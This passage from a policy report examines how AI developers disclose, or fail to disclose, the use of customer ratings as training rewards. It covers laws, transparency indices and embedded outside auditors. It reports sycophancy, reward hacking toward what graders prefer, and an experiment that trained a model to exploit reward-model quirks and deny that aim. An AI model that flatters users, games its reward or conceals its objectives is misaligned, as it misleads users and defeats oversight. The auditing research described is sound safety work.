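| Gemini 3 Pro card (2025) | Data from users of Google's products and from conversations with the model | Reinforcement learning, no weights | No score |
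| Grok 4.1 card (2025) | "Data from users or contractors" | Human feedback, checkable answers and AI graders, no weights | 19–23%, against 7% for Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.6 card (2026) | Anonymised work in Cursor | "Human and synthetic reward signals", no weights | 0.04%, against 0.01% for Grok 4.5 |
| Model Spec and Claude's constitution | Not their subject | Describe the behaviour to aim for | Both tell the model to avoid it |

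None of these documents compares two models that differ only in their use of customer feedback. In Grok 4.6's card, "human" could refer to either customers or paid annotators supplying the reward.

Release notes tend to be shorter and vaguer. In its note for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI mentioned better timing for saving memories, better problem-solving and a more proactive manner. It didn't mention the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outsiders learned about only after OpenAI rolled back the update. OpenAI then promised to announce even subtle changes.

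OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution record how each developer wanted its models to behave, so an outsider can check whether they do. If a model flatters people even though its developer's rules forbid it, something other than those rules has influenced it. The cause could equally be customers' ratings or a badly designed AI grader.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The average for 13 companies was about 41. IBM scored 95, so a company can stay in business while disclosing far more than the leading chatbot developers do. However, IBM doesn't depend on a popular chatbot. The scores also cover subjects such as energy use, so they are only a rough guide to disclosure about feedback.

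The individual indicators are more informative. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the same index, gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data. As evidence, it quotes OpenAI's sentence about information that users provide or generate, from the card for two models released in April 2025. OpenAI used nearly the same sentence for GPT-5.5 a year later. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's own products among the company's data sources, alongside web crawling, licensing and human annotation. This shows that some data comes from customers, but not how much or what Claude learned from it.

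### What the law compels

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, issued in July 2025, a developer must state whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other services, and describe those services in general terms. The summary covers every stage of training, including the later ones where ratings matter most, but the yes-or-no answer about user data doesn't show how many ratings the developer used.

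The Act also requires documentation that the public doesn't see. Developers must record the main choices they made in training and "what the model is designed to optimise for", and give this to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. An official could reasonably read this requirement as covering the rewards used in training, though the Act doesn't explicitly require developers to record how much weight each reward had. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, includes a form for the required information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

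California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. AB 2013 covers training data, and SB 53 covers the most powerful models.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Who sees it | Does it reach reward weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU training-data summary | Whether and from which services the developer used user data | The public | No |
| EU technical documentation | Training methods, design choices and what the model optimises for | EU and national authorities, on request | Possibly |
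| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of datasets, including whether they contain personal information | The public | No |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The public, with some risk summaries and incident reports going to the state | No |
| Attorneys general's letter | Tests for sycophancy, warnings to users and independent audits | Partly the public | No |

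SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It wouldn't cover a model that flatters millions of people about their business plans, although the total harm could be considerable. AB 2013 covers more ordinary data, but a company can state that its datasets contain personal information without distinguishing customers' ratings from web pages that include names. xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

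The EU's transitional rules give developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. This includes GPT-4o, the case people would most like to examine, but OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027, before the deadline.

In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, publish how quickly they detect and respond to them, and notify users who had been exposed to them. They also wanted outside auditors to be free to examine unreleased models and publish their findings without the companies' approval.

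The letter has no legal force by itself, but attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, and in many states they can demand internal documents during an investigation. Such a demand might be the most likely legal way to obtain the actual reward weights, because an investigator can ask for the records of one update instead of accepting a general summary. The weights might still never become public.

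### Looking for a hidden aim

An auditor with inside access still has to find the problem. Anthropic tested this in March 2025 by giving a version of Claude a hidden aim of getting high scores from the reward models used to train it, even when that made its answers worse. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the experiment.

Researchers first trained Claude on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of exploiting such quirks instead of 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

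Four teams that didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using methods such as searching the data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find the aim.

With only four teams, the result isn't strong statistical evidence that access made the difference. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that the failing team was the one without access. But the result makes sense, since a search of the training data could turn up documents that described the quirks outright. Marks and colleagues also found that a clever way of questioning the model could draw out signs of the aim.

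Commercial feedback would probably be harder to trace. Customers' preference for flattery would be spread thinly over millions of ratings, most of them reasonable, and no document in the training data would state it. The auditors also had an easier task, because they only had to discover what the model was aiming for. To trace a real model's flattery to its customers, they would also have to rule out paid annotators and AI graders as its source.

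Access to versions of a model from different points in training would help auditors. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model see problems too late. To see the effect of customer feedback, an auditor could compare the versions from immediately before and after the developer introduced users' ratings into training. Apollo has done similar work with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that their joint research found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

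OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's own methods, along with fixed tests and monitoring. An internal audit can have all the access it needs, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of what it found.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, outside assessors began working inside the two largest developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged in September that they would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that in October the company began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero's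 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR explains in the report that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If customer feedback were audited on the same terms, the public might learn that customers' ratings had made a model more flattering, but not see the experiment that showed it.

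Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and its people are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons to want other auditors too, but weaker reasons to dismiss what METR finds, particularly when it is unfavourable to Anthropic.

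OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four assessors the company signed up in November. Their terms differ, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of those terms.

Apollo's work comes closest to the question of rewards. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI will give them selected versions of the models from during training, relevant training data and records of how it intervened in training. But a model that flatters users because its developer rewarded their approval isn't subverting that developer's control, so Apollo could do its job thoroughly without examining that reward.

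METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can sample the model's attempts at tasks during that run. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, so it could report any sycophancy it found. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

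Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Under the unusually clear terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI declined, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It could still tell the public a good deal about sycophancy, for example by reporting that OpenAI had no adequate test for it.

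These descriptions of the assessors' work don't mention customers' ratings or the weights of different rewards. Some of the assessors could come across both, but examining them isn't an announced task for any of the four. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems better suited to examining them because it gives broader access and Amodei's pledge included training.

The limits on talking to staff could matter a lot too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Staff who thought the April 2025 update was too flattering discussed it on Slack, so an assessor with today's access might have examined the model and its test results and still missed the clearest warning.

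OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. About three weeks later, the attorneys general asked that testers be allowed to publish without approval. Apollo's new terms are still an improvement on the previous year's, since OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

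### Reasons for secrecy

Some of the secrecy protects customers. Their ratings are attached to conversations that can cover illnesses, marriages and employers' unreleased products. Removing names doesn't always make these conversations anonymous, so no company should publish them to let outsiders check the rewards it uses in training.

Outsiders mostly need totals rather than individual conversations. A company could publish what share of its ratings came from free, paid and business accounts, which subjects they concerned, and how often users approved of wrong answers. Anthropic's Clio, a system that groups conversations by subject and reports only on sufficiently large groups, shows that software can produce such summaries without a person reading every chat. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude reported how often users approved of potentially harmful conversations, and it did not reveal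 who those users were.

Competition is a stronger reason to withhold training details. A company may spend months on expensive experiments to develop a reward recipe that a rival could copy in an afternoon. Anthropic includes training information among the things it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. It said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

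That argument applies to publication but not to confidential access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, made this point to Anthropic on December 4, after it declined to give the committee METR's full report. He accepts the case for withholding sensitive material from the public but asks for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

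Competing AI companies have already let the same outside organization examine them confidentially. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR found that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report assessed the risks of AI agents inside the companies, but a similar arrangement could cover the rewards used to train models.

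A company could also worry that people would manipulate a signal if they knew how much it counted. This is a real danger when the signal is rare. An organised group could have raised the rate of hearts on Meta AI by 10% by adding 100 for every million responses. But the group would need to know only that hearts count, not how much, and Meta has published this along with the weights it tried. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting each person's influence, or by publishing the weights only after it retires the model.

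Auditors can also examine a reward without seeing any customer's conversation or taking the reward's recipe off the company's premises. They could have the company's full mixture of rewards score flattering and frank answers, then publish how often the flattering answer scored higher and how that changed when the company set the weight on users' ratings to zero. This would take far less computing than training matched models, but it would show only what training encourages. Someone would still have to check what the model learned.
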